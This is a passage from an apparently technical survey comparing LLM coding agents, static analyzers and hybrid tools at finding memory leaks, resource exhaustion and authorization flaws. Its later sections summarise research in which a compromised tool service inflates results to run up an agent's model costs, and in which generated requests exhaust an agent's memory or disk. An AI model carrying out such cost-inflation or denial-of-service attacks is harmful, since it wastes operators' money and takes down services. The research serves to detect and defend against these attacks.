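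Running the program would give stronger evidence than either kind of judgment. In *Agentic Interpretation* (2026), the system confirms a Java leak only if a file handle opened at the reported line is still open in the operating system when the program's main function returns. It excludes handles held by the test setup itself. A run without a leak does not prove the code is safe, because another input could still cause one.

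The study cannot measure recall on current code, but CodeQL's results give a rough minimum for how many leaks the agents missed in ImageMagick. Codex labelled 15 of CodeQL's 141 ImageMagick warnings as real, while Codex itself reported three real leaks and Claude Code one. If the 15 are separate leaks, Codex missed at least 12 of them and Claude Code at least 14. Some may be duplicates or labelling errors, but they are unlikely all to be mistakes. In the earlier version of the study, two researchers checked ten of CodeQL's ImageMagick warnings by hand and judged one real, which is nearly the same proportion.

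An analyzer that found only 6% of the known leaks found more real leaks in ImageMagick than both agents combined. It also gave 126 false warnings, so developers would have to check more than nine warnings for each real leak.

The agents cannot have read everything in the larger code bases. The kernel's sound code has about 1.25 million lines, or over 12 million tokens (words or fragments of words) at roughly ten tokens a line. Codex's largest input for any project was 6 million tokens, and agents typically process some of the same text again at each step. Codex's two warnings about the sound code were both real, but they give little indication of how many leaks remain there.

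Cost does not explain why the agents stopped early. Codex averaged 15 minutes and $5.38 per project, and Claude Code averaged 13 minutes and $9.67. CodeQL averaged 21 minutes and had no model fees. A team could afford to run either agent many times on separate parts of a project, although *PROBE*'s results suggest that this would produce many more reports to check.

### Newer models

The recall figures for agents on leaks come from one study, with one run per agent, and both companies have since replaced the models tested. Tests of newer models cover bugs or vulnerabilities in general. One of them, *PROBE*, includes both the older GPT-5.4 and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol. At medium reasoning effort, a setting for how much work the model does before answering, GPT-5.4 found 11.0% of the maintainers' bugs and GPT-5.6 Sol found 16.9%. At high effort, GPT-5.6 Sol found 20.8%. Precision was close to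 7% in all three cases, so the newer model found more bugs mainly by reporting more issues.

These recall figures are far below those in the leak study because the agents had to look for every kind of bug in a whole project. The 7% also badly understates how often the agents were right. Paina and colleagues had a panel of language models examine a sample of reports that matched no fixed bug, and the panel confirmed 84% as real. When both reached a verdict, a human grader agreed with the panel 93% of the time. The Java precision figures of 52% and 42% are probably somewhat too low for the same reason.

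Claude Sonnet 5 was one of three models for which only 64% to 73% of reports were valid, compared with 89% to 95% for the others. Claude Code also had a lower share of valid reports than Codex on current leaks, and that gap was much larger. Because the tasks differ, the smaller gap here does not show that Claude's false reports of leaks have become less common.

*PROBE* also shows that a model's recall can stay steady between runs while the individual bugs it finds change. Over ten runs, GPT-5.6 Luna's recall had a standard deviation of only half a percentage point, but on average just 57% of the findings in one run appeared in another. The leak study's totals probably vary more between runs than *PROBE*'s, because it has only 50 leaks in each language and each leak accounts for two percentage points of recall. Combining runs can also find more bugs. Muse Spark 1.3 found an average of 15.9%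 of the bugs per run and 26.7% over five runs combined.

In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that the newest models in these comparisons, GPT-6 sol and Claude Opus 5.5, each caught about three in four real vulnerabilities introduced by changes to C, C++ and Rust projects such as Firefox and OpenSSL. They give no separate result for leaks. Their scoring was stricter than that of Li and colleagues, since an agent had to explain the cause of the flaw as well as locate it. In 68% of the misses, the agent reported a different problem in the right file, so scoring by location could inflate recall. This should affect leaks less than most defects, because a warning that names the unreleased memory already gives most of the explanation.

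### What purpose-built analyzers can do

Other work supports the static analyzers' low scores, at least for their standard rules. On seven C and C++ projects, Huang and colleagues found that unmodified CodeQL detected 19 leaks, the analyzer Infer 3 and Semgrep 2. Their own system, which supplies the missing information about memory functions, detected 52. However, one analyzer's results may be a poor guide to another's. *Agentic Interpretation* reports that Infer and SonarQube flag largely different places in Java code even when looking for the same class of defect.

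Standard rules are also a poor guide to what an analyzer can do when experts build it for one job. The Linux kernel counts how many parts of the system are using an object and frees it when the count reaches zero. If a driver fails to lower the count, the object stays in memory permanently. If it lowers the count too often, the kernel may free an object that is still in use. *Automatic Detection of Reference Counting Bugs in Linux Kernel Drivers* (Hattori, Kobayashi and Sakayori, 2026) presents DRVHORN, an analyzer built to find these mistakes without a language model.

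Hattori and colleagues ran their tool on all the platform drivers in version 6.6 of the Linux kernel. Of its 777 reports, 545 were real bugs, 424 of them previously unknown, for a false discovery rate of about 30%. This rate is not directly comparable with CodeQL's or Codex's, because some of the bugs are not leaks and the code differs from the kernel code in Li and colleagues' test. But the result shows that a fixed procedure can check a large body of kernel code and still produce mostly correct reports. This required modelling how the kernel calls its drivers, and a team would need experts to repeat that work for a different kind of resource or a different system.

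## Combining a language model with a leak analyzer

DRVHORN works well because experts described how kernel code acquires and releases one kind of resource. A language model can draft such a description from the source code, and an analyzer can then trace the paths. In other research, a fixed program chooses which functions to examine, and the model traces the paths through them.

Li and colleagues exposed a weakness in CodeQL by giving it a correct list of each project's memory functions. Having a language model supply the list addresses that weakness, but the model's list will contain mistakes.

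### Labelling acquisitions, releases and checks

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Static Resource Leak Detection via LLM-based Resource-Oriented Intention Inference*, describe INFERROI, which looks for leaks in one Java method at a time. Their main example is an Android program that opened an `AndroidHttpClient` and never closed it. Eight existing detectors missed the leak because none had that class on its list. The repaired version looks roughly like this:

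```java
AndroidHttpClient client = null;
try {
    client = AndroidHttpClient.newInstance(agent);   // acquires
    // download an image
} finally {
    if (client != null)                              // checks
        client.close();                              // releases
}
```

INFERROI numbers the lines of the method and sends it to GPT-4 with a prompt to identify the objects that can leak, the calls that acquire and release them, and the conditions that check whether they are open. A program then extracts the line numbers from the answer, and later steps do not use GPT-4.

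An ordinary algorithm lists the paths through the method. On each path it keeps a count for each resource, adding one at an acquisition and subtracting one at a release. If any count is above zero at the end, it marks the path as risky. In the example, the path through `close()` ends at zero. The path that skips `close()` ends at one, although nothing leaks there because `client` is null.

A second pass removes this kind of false alarm. If every path on one side of a check is risky and no path on the other side is, the algorithm assumes the resource was not open on the risky side. This is usually reasonable, since code that closed a client only when it was null would crash. But if the model mislabels an unrelated condition as a check, the algorithm can dismiss a real leak.

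Wang and colleagues tested INFERROI on code from before and after known leaks were repaired. In Android apps, INFERROI found 51 of 86 leaks (59%) and flagged 16 of the repaired versions (19%). On a larger set of 784 Java leaks from JLeaks, it found 62.5% and flagged 19.5% of the repaired versions. The static analyzer PMD found fewer of the JLeaks leaks (43.5%) but also flagged fewer of the repaired versions (5%). With equal numbers of leaking and repaired versions, INFERROI's precision was about 76% in both tests. Some of the supposedly repaired versions still leaked, so its actual false-positive rate was somewhat lower.

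The path search made a large difference. When Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4 directly to find leaks in the Android code, it flagged 57 of the leaking versions and 58 of the repaired ones, so it could not tell them apart. When they asked it to identify acquisitions and releases first, it flagged 49 and 26. INFERROI, which uses the path search instead of the model to make the final judgment, flagged 51 and 16.

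The researchers also looked for new leaks in 200 methods from current projects. They chose 100 because the code contained words such as "stream" or "lock", and drew the other 100 at random from Apache Lucene, a search library. INFERROI reported 29 leaks in the first group, 26 of them real, and three in the second, all real. Developers had confirmed seven of the leaks when the paper was written, and the researchers judged the other reports themselves.

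INFERROI cannot track a resource across methods, but its labels can help an analyzer that does. With INFERROI's acquisition and release labels for Lucene, CodeQL found 41 real leaks instead of 29, and its false reports rose only from 5 to 8.

### Writing lists of C and C++ memory functions

*LAMeD* (Shemetova, Shenbin and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write annotations that mark which functions allocate or free memory, for use by a leak analyzer. The researchers tested the annotations with CodeQL and Cooddy, an open-source analyzer. LAMeD gives the model each function and prompts it to identify the variables that point to newly allocated or freed memory. If the function allocates memory, LAMeD also prompts the model to say whether the result is part of a larger structure that the caller passed in, because the caller should not free such memory separately. A program then converts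 the answers into each analyzer's format.

In one of their examples, from the software-package library libsolv, the analyzer misses a leak because it does not recognize that the project's own function `solv_chksum_create` allocates memory. It misses the kernel leak involving `dev_alloc_skb` for the same reason.

The test set contained 43 leaks that developers had already fixed in seven C projects. With the annotations, CodeQL and Cooddy each found ten leaks instead of five, raising recall from 12% to 23%. The number of warnings grew much faster. In curl, a data-transfer tool, CodeQL found three of the 14 known leaks instead of two, while its average number of warnings per version rose from 13 to 222. Shemetova and colleagues report no new leaks and did not check the extra warnings, so the precision is unknown.

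A single wrong annotation can cause many false warnings, because the analyzer may report every call to the function. Even a correct annotation can cause false warnings if a program uses the same function to create both objects that the caller must free and objects that a queue will free later.

The lists were also incomplete. The researchers tested their chosen model, Codestral, on cJSON, a small library they had labelled by hand. Its best configuration reached 93% precision but only 58% recall. It missed `cJSON_malloc`, which CodeQL's own rule recognises from the function's name and signature. Such gaps probably help explain why CodeQL gained less from these lists than from Li and colleagues' complete list, although the two tests used different leaks.

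MemHint, which Huang and colleagues published in March 2026, checks the model's work more thoroughly. Gemini 3 Flash first labels functions that allocate or free memory. Z3, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, then tests whether each labelled function can do so on some path. Of 14,679 labels, 5,262 passed. CodeQL and Infer use these labels to search for leaks, and Z3 checks their warnings for a path on which the program neither frees the memory nor hands it to other code. Gemini 3.1 Pro reviews the warnings that remain.

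| Stage | CodeQL | Infer |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings using the labels | 4,595 | 4,532 |
| Left after Z3's check | 631 | 728 |
| Left after the model's review | 72 | 64 |
| Real leaks, judged by people | 42 (58%) | 31 (48%) |

Developers have confirmed or fixed 49 of the 52 different leaks that the two analyzers found between them. One was in the cryptographic library OpenSSL, where a function returned without freeing a data structure under one combination of conditions. Huang and colleagues ran OpenSSL on 9.8 billion automatically generated inputs over 24 hours without triggering that leak. They also gave CodeQL more detailed leak queries, but without the labels these found no more leaks than the standard queries, so the improvement came from the labels.

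MemHint's precision is high for a leak detector run on whole projects, but Huang and colleagues did not measure its recall on a set of known leaks. Its filters may also discard real leaks. Huang and colleagues checked 50 of the 1,223 warnings that the model dismissed and found no real leaks, but with a sample of that size, up to about 6% of the dismissed warnings, or roughly 70, could still be real at 95% confidence. They report no similar check of the 7,768 warnings that Z3 removed.

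### Tracing paths in a fixed workflow

*RepoAudit* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has the model do more of the analysis. A program first finds places where a leak could begin, such as calls to known allocation functions. The model then traces the allocated memory through one function at a time. If the memory passes to another function, the program gives the model that function next, up to a limit of four. When RepoAudit finds a path that never releases the memory, it checks that the steps could happen in that order and that the conditions along the path do not contradict each other before it reports a leak.

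Using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, RepoAudit found all five previously reported leaks in its original test, plus eight new ones, and made three false reports. Its precision was 81% for leaks, close to the 78% for all the bug types tested. In nine further projects, it found 75 real leaks and made 10 false reports. However, 67 of the 75 were in a single program, memcached, so the total is weak evidence of how well the method works on other programs.

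*KNighter* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses the model even earlier, to write the analyzer's rules. Given a patch that fixed a bug in the Linux kernel, the model describes the mistake, plans how to detect it and writes a checker for the Clang Static Analyzer. KNighter keeps the checker only if it gives fewer warnings on the repaired code than on the original. This is weaker than a paired test, because a checker can pass while giving up to 49 warnings on the repaired code.

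KNighter, using OpenAI's o3-mini, produced checkers that passed for 39 of 61 patches, including three of the five that fixed memory leaks. The project as a whole found 92 new kernel bugs, most of which were not leaks. In the main test, people examined 90 reports that a model had already screened and judged 29 of them false, a false discovery rate of 32%. There is no separate rate for leaks.

BugStone also starts from a past patch but has the model judge each similar piece of code. Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) report in *One Bug, Hundreds Behind* that it flagged 22,568 places in the kernel. They examined 400 of these and judged 246 (about 62%) valid. The valid findings included resource leaks, but most of the evidence again concerns bugs in general.

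### Results in an independent test

Li and colleagues tested three of these systems on the same known leaks and current projects they used to test the coding agents. They ran each system with its original model and with GPT-5.4. They tested INFERROI on the Java leaks, and RepoAudit and KNighter on the C and C++ leaks.

| System and model | Known leaks found (of 50) | Precision on known leaks | False warnings in current projects |
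|---|---|---|---|
| INFERROI, GPT-4 | 31 (62%) | 15.7% | 375 of 389 sampled (96.4%) |
| INFERROI, GPT-5.4 | 33 (66%) | 20.5% | 338 of 352 sampled (96.0%) |
| RepoAudit, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | No warnings | No warnings |
| RepoAudit, GPT-5.4 | 0 | No warnings | No warnings |
| KNighter, o3-mini | 0 | No warnings | No warnings |
| KNighter, GPT-5.4 | 0 | No warnings | No warnings |

INFERROI's recall was almost the same as in the original study, though the two results are not fully independent because Li and colleagues also drew their Java leaks from JLeaks. But INFERROI's precision fell from 76% in the original test to about 4% in current projects.

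Much of that fall probably comes from the base rate of leaks. Half of the versions in the original test leaked. If only 1% of methods that use a resource leaked, the original recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of about 3%. The actual base rate in the current projects is unknown, so the close agreement may be partly luck. The base rate also helps explain why INFERROI did so well on the 100 methods that Wang and colleagues selected by keyword, because more than a quarter of those methods leaked.

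The 96% figure also comes mostly from one project, the Java library RxJava. INFERROI with GPT-4 gave 890 warnings there, and 98% of the 300 that Li and colleagues sampled were false. In the other two Java projects, 81 of 89 warnings (91%) were false. The most common cause of false warnings was mislabelling, such as treating a harmless call as one that acquires a resource.

The sample of warnings from each version of INFERROI contained 14 real leaks, compared with five from Codex and eight from Claude Code in the same three projects. Someone would have to check about 28 of the GPT-4 version's warnings to find each real leak. The count of 14 is uncertain because Codex labelled the warnings, and a few labelling mistakes among hundreds of false warnings could change it considerably.

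RepoAudit and KNighter found none of the 50 leaks in this test. RepoAudit missed them because it recognises only common allocation functions by default, so it never began tracing them. When Li and colleagues supplied the projects' own functions, RepoAudit with GPT-5.4 found 24.

KNighter's checkers look for particular functions, such as `kfree`, used in the way that the original patch corrected. Li and colleagues generated checkers from 18 of the original study's patches, and none matched any of the 50 leaks. KNighter has found new kernel bugs because a checker built from one mistake can find others like it, but a small collection of such checkers cannot serve as a general leak detector.

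### Why stronger models added little recall

With GPT-5.4 in place of GPT-4, INFERROI found two more of the 50 leaks, which could easily be chance in a single run. False warnings in the files with known leaks fell more clearly, from 166 to 128. This fits the model's limited role, since better labels prevent some false warnings but cannot help the algorithm follow a resource into another method. Wang and colleagues found that many of INFERROI's misses in Android apps involved callbacks, where the operating system decides when a method runs.

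In the INFERROI paper's own comparison of models, the tool found 48 of the 86 Android leaks with Gemma2-9B, which is small enough to run on a single graphics processor. That was only three fewer than with GPT-4. But it found just 39 with Llama3-8B, so the model cannot be too weak.

RepoAudit provides the clearest evidence that a workflow can reduce the number of leaks a model finds. When both used GPT-5.4 and the same list of memory functions, RepoAudit found 48% of the leaks and Codex found 90%. RepoAudit requires the model to describe paths in a fixed format, which another program reads. Li and colleagues found that these descriptions were often incomplete or that the program failed to read them correctly. Codex can open another file or search again when something is unclear.

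In KNighter, a stronger model may write a better checker for a given patch, but it still has only the mistake in that patch to work from. These results therefore show that model ability matters less for finding leaks when a system asks the model a narrow question or never shows it the relevant code, not that model ability is unimportant.

### Where the analyzer still helps

INFERROI can handle long files because it examines one method at a time, but it can still miss leaks in very long methods. Among the 200 methods Wang and colleagues scanned, it missed a leak that PMD found in a method of more than 400 lines.

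Examining each method separately also causes errors, because the code that releases a resource may be in another method. Li and colleagues attributed 15% of INFERROI's false warnings with GPT-4, and 22% with GPT-5.4, to missing context from other functions. Feeding the labels into CodeQL, as Wang and colleagues did for Lucene, is one way to keep the systematic search without being limited to one method at a time.

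Analyzers can also make repeated reviews cheaper. Once KNighter has generated a checker, a team can run it on later versions without paying for a model. MemHint's labels cost about $11 per project, and a team can reuse them until the project's memory functions change. But RepoAudit calls the model throughout its search, so its cost depends on how many starting points it finds. Guo and colleagues reported an average of $2.54 per project. Li and colleagues, who used the same model on different and often larger projects, measured an average of $173 and a maximum of $1,248.

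Li and colleagues' correct list helped both agents they tested, so a model-written list might help an agent too. MemHint's labelling stage could produce a similar list automatically, but none of these studies gave an agent a model-written list.

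## Detecting excessive resource consumption from source code

Uncontrolled resource consumption (CWE-400 and CWE-770) is harder to label than a leak because the code seldom shows how much use is too much. A web service might, for example, read each uploaded file into memory and accept files of up to 50 MB. Twenty simultaneous uploads need about 1 GB, and 100 need about 5 GB, which would crash a server with 4 GB of memory but not one with 16 GB. A reviewer who has only the code cannot tell whether the 50 MB limit is low enough, because the number of simultaneous uploads may depend on the web server's settings and the available memory depends on the machine.

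### Disputed labels

Running a program does not conclusively show whether it consumes excessive resources either, as von Arx, Mündler and colleagues (2026) found in *AUTOBAXBUILDER*. Their system has GPT-5 write security tests for small web applications, then runs the tests on versions of those applications written by various language models. A test for CWE-400 typically sends requests to the running application and monitors its memory. The application fails if its memory use passes a set threshold.

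In BaxBench, an older benchmark with tests written by security experts, an application usually fails only if a small request causes a large jump in memory use. GPT-5's tests often just sent many requests at once. A server handling more requests should use more memory, so crossing the memory threshold does not show that the code is at fault. Protection against a flood of requests also often belongs in the web server's configuration, and many frameworks don't let the application's author add it.

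Four people, three of them co-authors, reviewed the tests for 12 applications. They rated the security tests sound in 97% of their judgments, but every CWE-400 test had at least one reviewer who called it unsound. The researchers therefore left CWE-400 out of their main scores. When they included it, the overall trends held, but the models' security scores were slightly lower. The researchers attribute the drop to false detections.

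The small change in the totals hides large differences between applications. Only one of 40 working programs for converting ZIP archives to text passed its CWE-400 test, compared with about 95% of 185 working forums. Some of that gap may reflect real flaws, since a small archive can expand into an enormous file. But there is no agreed definition of excessive consumption, so nobody can say how much of the gap does, and any recall or precision figures for CWE-400 are uncertain for the same reason.

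### An early figure for unprompted warnings

Sajadi, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Consider Security?*, measured how often models point out security weaknesses when nobody has asked about security. They gave Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B a set of 300 Stack Overflow questions that included code CodeQL had flagged as insecure. The models mentioned uncontrolled resource consumption (CWE-400) in 11% of the relevant cases. They mentioned secrets written to log files, the weakness they raised most often, in 31%. They mentioned regular expressions that can take extremely long on certain inputs (CWE-1333) at most once.

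These models are now several generations old, and the rate was low partly because the prompts didn't ask about security. The researchers took 50 questions that had drawn no warning and added the words "Address security vulnerabilities". GPT-4 Turbo then gave a warning for 25 of them. When the prompt also included CodeQL's description of the flaw, it addressed 44. Those 50 questions covered all kinds of weakness, so the results don't give a corrected rate for CWE-400. Sajadi and colleagues also describe CWE-400 in one summary as concerning control of file names, which is a different weakness, so the 11% may not be reliable even for these older models.

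Newer tests cover narrower problems that are easier to define. One is running time that grows much faster than the input.

### Running time that outgrows the input

This Python function removes any `<` characters from the start of a name:

```python
def strip_markers(name):
    while name[:1] == "<":
        name = name[1:]      # copies all the remaining text
    return name
```

Python cannot change an existing string, so `name[1:]` creates a new one by copying everything after the first character. If the name consists of N markers, the first pass copies N − 1 characters, the next copies N − 2, and so on:

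(N − 1) + (N − 2) + … + 1 + 0 = N(N − 1)/2

With 1,000 markers, the code copies about 500,000 characters. With a million, it copies about 500 billion, so an input 1,000 times longer takes about a million times as much work. A programmer can fix this by counting the markers first and slicing the string once.

Inefficient algorithmic complexity, which MITRE lists as CWE-407, is easier to label than excessive memory use because the growth rate doesn't depend on how fast the machine is. Before calling it a security flaw, someone still has to consider how long an input an outsider can send.

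The function above simplifies an example in *ShadowProbe* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026), taken from CPython, the standard Python implementation. *ShadowProbe* calls such hidden resource use "shadow complexity", because nothing in `name[1:]` indicates that it copies the rest of the string. The running time can even depend on which Python implementation runs the program. CPython can often append to a string without copying the whole string, but PyPy may copy it every time. The same loop of appends can therefore take roughly linear time in CPython and quadratic time in PyPy.

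### Measuring growth with ShadowProbe

ShadowProbe first uses a static filter to select functions that contain nested loops, recursion, or loops with operations that are slower than they look. It then gathers the definitions each function needs to run. A language model writes several input generators, each meant to make the function as slow as possible at any chosen input size. ShadowProbe keeps the generator that makes running time grow fastest.

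Finally, it runs the function on larger and larger inputs, three times at each size, and fits a curve to the times. If running time follows T(n) = Cnᵏ, doubling the input multiplies the time by 2ᵏ, so a function that takes four times as long on twice the input has k = 2, or quadratic growth. Comparing several sizes makes the result less sensitive to random delays in any one run.

The main test used 281 functions that the filter had selected from CPython's email module. Researchers inspected them by hand and judged 69 flawed. One baseline was HypoFuzz, a program that runs code on many generated inputs and, in this test, favoured inputs that made the code run slowly.

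| Method | Flawed functions found (of 69) | Sound functions flagged (of 212) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShadowProbe, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 49 (71%) | 27 (13%) | 65% |
| ShadowProbe, GPT-4.1 | 51 (74%) | 37 (17%) | 58% |
| ShadowProbe, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, without timing runs | 5 (7%) | 7 (3%) | 42% |
| HypoFuzz | 5 (7%) | 0 | 100% |

Without timing runs, the model had to judge growth from the code and the test it had prepared, and it found only 5 of the 69 flaws (7%). This is the most direct comparison here between reading code and measuring it, but Xie and colleagues tested the reading-only version with just one inexpensive model, which cost about $0.006 per function in the full system. A stronger model might find many more of these flaws, so 7% is a poor estimate of what the best current reviewers can do.

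The 69 flaws are also not independent. Several functions in the module are slow because they call the same quadratic parser, so whether a method recognises that parser affects several results at once. The filter had discarded 248 functions, two of which contained causes of slowness not found elsewhere, so recall across the whole module was slightly lower than 71%.

ShadowProbe identified the correct class of growth for all ten textbook Java algorithms in one test, averaging 379 seconds per algorithm. SPF-WCA, which analyses possible paths mathematically, got nine right and averaged 1,790 seconds. A third tool, Badger, took 3,085 seconds and does not classify growth. This test is less convincing than the email one because a language model has probably seen the worst inputs for quicksort many times in training.

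ShadowProbe also found 162 previously unknown flaws in CPython, the Java Development Kit, the Zig and Rust compilers, and vLLM, which runs language models. Maintainers have confirmed 84 and fixed 41 of those. The researchers screened the reports by hand before counting them, so these numbers do not give a false discovery rate.

One of the flaws had been in CPython since 2013. A routine in the `functools` module recomputes the same results for every parent class. If each class inherits from the previous two, the repeated work grows exponentially, and about 30 classes are enough to cause millions of calls. Storing each result avoids the repeated work.

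### Loops and bills in LLM agents

Software built around a language model can waste money as well as memory and time, because its operator usually pays for each model call. Such programs often contain a loop like this:

```python
reply = model(messages)
while reply.wants_tool:
    messages += [reply, run_tool(reply)]
    reply = model(messages)      # another paid call
```

The loop ends only when the model stops requesting tools. A turn limit would end it even if the model kept requesting them.

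*When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes IAL-Scan, a static analyzer for loops of this kind. It traces how model calls, tools and retries lead back to one another, including through connections that a framework makes implicitly. It then checks whether an effective limit covers the whole cycle. In 6,549 repositories it reported 74 problems, and manual review confirmed 68 of them in 47 projects, a precision of 92%.

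That precision is high for a problem found in fewer than 1% of the repositories. IAL-Scan achieves it by checking whether any effective limit exists, which is much easier to determine from code than whether a program uses too many resources. Its recall is unknown. The researchers also excluded agents that make no progress in ways that can't be seen in the code.

A reviewer who sees only part of a system may wrongly conclude that it has no limit. *$\lambda_A$* (2026), an analysis of 663 agent configurations from GitHub, identifies six ways of stopping an agent. Some are in the framework's code, so a configuration file with no stopping rule may still describe an agent that stops.

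The cost of a long loop also grows faster than the number of calls. Many agents send all earlier tool results back to the model with every new call. If the initial prompt has P tokens and each tool result adds T tokens, the total input over N calls is

N × P + T × N(N − 1)/2

This has the same quadratic term as the string example. With a 1,000-token prompt and 2,000-token results, ten calls process 100,000 input tokens, while 100 calls process 10 million.

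Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, studied how a compromised outside service could exploit this growth by returning inflated results. Their most expensive attack session cost $3.40 at list prices, compared with $0.025 for the most expensive of nine ordinary sessions. Their defence checks four quantities before each model call: the size of the prompt, its growth since the last call, the number of repeated calls and the total spent. When they replayed 41 recorded attacks, the defence stopped all of them under each of three settings. In a live test, it blocked all ten attack sessions and let all 20 ordinary tasks finish.

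These checks enforce a threshold that the operator has chosen, so they don't need to identify an attack. The threshold supplies information that a reviewer lacks when looking only at the code. The operator can still choose the wrong threshold. Of 69 attack sessions with a known cost, 51 exceeded $0.10, but a long legitimate task could easily exceed that too.

Such safeguards appear to be uncommon. Zhang and colleagues read the full code of 95 randomly chosen projects that connect models to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. Seventeen had at least one of the four kinds of safeguard, and only one limited cost. The researchers argue that the application calling the model should enforce the limits, so a project without these safeguards is not necessarily flawed.

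### Combining code analysis with monitored runs

Agents can also fill the memory or disk of the machine they run on. *Autonomy Comes with Costs* (Luo, Dai et al., USENIX Security 2026) presents AgentDoS, which looks for these flaws by analysing the code and then running it. A static stage built on CodeQL finds where the agent stores data and determines whether it keeps the data for one reply, one chat session or permanently. GPT-4.1 then writes requests meant to reach those places and use a lot of resources. AgentDoS reports a flaw if the agent stops responding.

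AgentDoS reported 36 flaws in 16 of 20 open-source agents, and all 36 were real. Its static stage had flagged 2,025 suspect locations. If a reviewer had reported every one, and only the 36 were flawed, precision would have been about 2%. AgentDoS therefore relied mainly on the runs to distinguish flaws from ordinary storage. The runs used about six hours of processor time and cost $44 in model fees per agent.

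One agent limited each download to 30 seconds, or roughly 300 MB, and limited the number of turns in a session. Both limits worked, but the agent never deleted the downloaded files, so they accumulated over many sessions until the disk was full. A reviewer who checked only for limits would have approved this code. To find the flaw by reading, the reviewer would have to notice that nothing deletes the files when a session ends.

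Luo and colleagues report a recall of 94.7%, or 36 of 38 flaws, which is probably much too high. They found the two flaws that AgentDoS missed by reading a random sample of 103 locations it had not flagged, about 5% of all unflagged locations. If the rest contained flaws at the same rate, AgentDoS would have missed about 39 flaws, and its recall would be about 50%. Because the sample contained only two flaws, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to nearly 90%.

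The same caution applies to their comparison with AgentFuzz, an earlier tool that found 3 of the 38 flaws, because AgentDoS had already found most of those flaws. The gap is still informative because the researchers gave AgentFuzz the same suspect locations and test for failure. In 30 of its 35 misses, its requests did not make the agent use enough resources. In the other five, it started a new session each time, so data kept within a session could not build up.

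### What reading and measuring can reveal

Running an agent does not reveal every flaw, and AgentDoS missed some for this reason. In one case, an agent normally deleted its downloaded files after each session, but a specially chosen file name could put a file outside the folder it cleaned, and no test request used such a name. In another case, the code stored about 2 KB of model output at a time and would have needed more than 24 hours to exhaust the machine, while each test lasted at most 20 minutes. The researchers classed that case as impractical to exploit, but it might still matter to an operator who leaves an agent running for months.

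Reading can also provide a guaranteed maximum, which a finite set of runs cannot. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, prove one for workflows in which a failed step can send work back to an earlier step. If step i allows mᵢ attempts and the whole workflow allows R such repairs, the total number of attempts is at most

(R + 1) × (m₁ + m₂ + …)

A workflow with three steps, four attempts per step and two repairs can make at most 36 attempts. The repair limit has to apply to the whole workflow, because if each step had its own limit, two steps could keep sending work back to each other forever.

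This guarantee holds only if the program enforces the limits. Bhardwaj and colleagues found six limits in their own work that they had declared in a readable place but enforced nowhere. To confirm that a declared limit is enforced, a reviewer has to trace it to the code that stops the program, or run the program past the limit.

| Problem | Reading the code | Running it under a budget |
|---|---|---|
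| No limit on a loop or upload | Often visible, if the reviewer also checks the framework | Appears only if a test input triggers it |
| A declared limit that nothing enforces | Easy to miss | Appears if the test exceeds the limit |
| Hidden cost in a library or language | Requires knowledge of how it works | Appears as growth across input sizes |
| Slow accumulation over days | Visible as missing deletion | A short run will probably miss it |
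| Total memory use or cost in one deployment | Usually impossible to determine | Measurable for the load tested |

A budget that stays in force after testing can also limit the effects of flaws that both methods missed, although it may interrupt useful work. Cutting what the agent keeps can also disrupt useful work. Zhang and colleagues tested agents from two model providers on 12 tasks that depended on earlier tool results. When they deleted those results to save money, the agents completed 2 tasks with each provider. When they replaced the results with short summaries, the agents completed 10 with one provider and 11 with the other. In a separate set of tasks, keeping everything cost 21% to 36% more on average than deleting or summarising the results.

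## Finding missing authorization checks in whole applications

Running a program can reveal excessive resource use, but it won't reveal a missing authorization check unless the tester knows which users the program should deny access to. The code usually contains clues about this policy, but they may be scattered across an application with hundreds of routes. An LLM reviewer can therefore miss an authorization flaw either because it misjudges the code or because it never reads the relevant part.

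### Semgrep's test of simple prompts

In an early measurement, *Can LLMs Detect IDORs?* (2025), Semgrep researchers asked coding agents to find every IDOR in an application without giving them a list of routes or a procedure. The study builds on Semgrep's *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025), which covered 11 large open-source Python applications. The researchers told each agent that people had already reported several IDORs in the code, which may have encouraged false reports by implying that there was something to find.

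The three set-ups made 108 reports, of which the researchers judged 15 real and 93 false. Claude Code with Sonnet 4 made 59 reports, 13 of them real, for a precision of 22%. Codex made 44 reports with GPT-5-Codex, two of them real, and five with o4-mini, all false. The 22% matches one of Moxon's two conflicting figures for Claude Code, but the study does not support the other, that 88% of Claude Code's IDOR reports were false.

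The researchers also sorted the reports by where the application enforced access. Each cell shows how many reports were real:

| Where the check was | Claude Code, Sonnet 4 | Codex, GPT-5-Codex | Codex, o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 11 of 16 | 0 of 5 | No reports |
| In the same function or file | 3 of 6 | 1 of 25 | 0 of 4 |
| Spread across several files | 0 of 19 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 1 |
| In middleware or the framework | 0 of 18 | 0 of 4 | No reports |

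Middleware is code that a framework runs automatically around a route, so the route's own code may not refer to it. Claude Code was right in 14 of 22 reports when the check was absent or nearby, and in none of 37 when it was elsewhere. The categories add up to 16 real flaws, one more than the study's total, because they include 14 for Claude Code instead of 13. The difference is too small to affect the pattern.

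In simplified form, one of the false reports concerned code like this:

```python
@app.get("/projects/<int:number>")
def show_project(number):
    return render(fetch_project(number))     # no check in sight

# in another file
def fetch_project(number):
    project = db.get(Project, number)
    if not project.user_has_access(current_user):
        raise Forbidden()
    return project
```

An agent that reads only the route will conclude that anyone can open any project. Incomplete reading can therefore cause false alarms as well as misses. But 24 of GPT-5-Codex's 42 false reports concerned routes whose protection was in the same function or file, so those look more like misjudgments than the result of incomplete reading.

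Like other tests on current software, the study has no recall figure. Semgrep announced its competing product eight days later.

### How ABSENTIA works through an application

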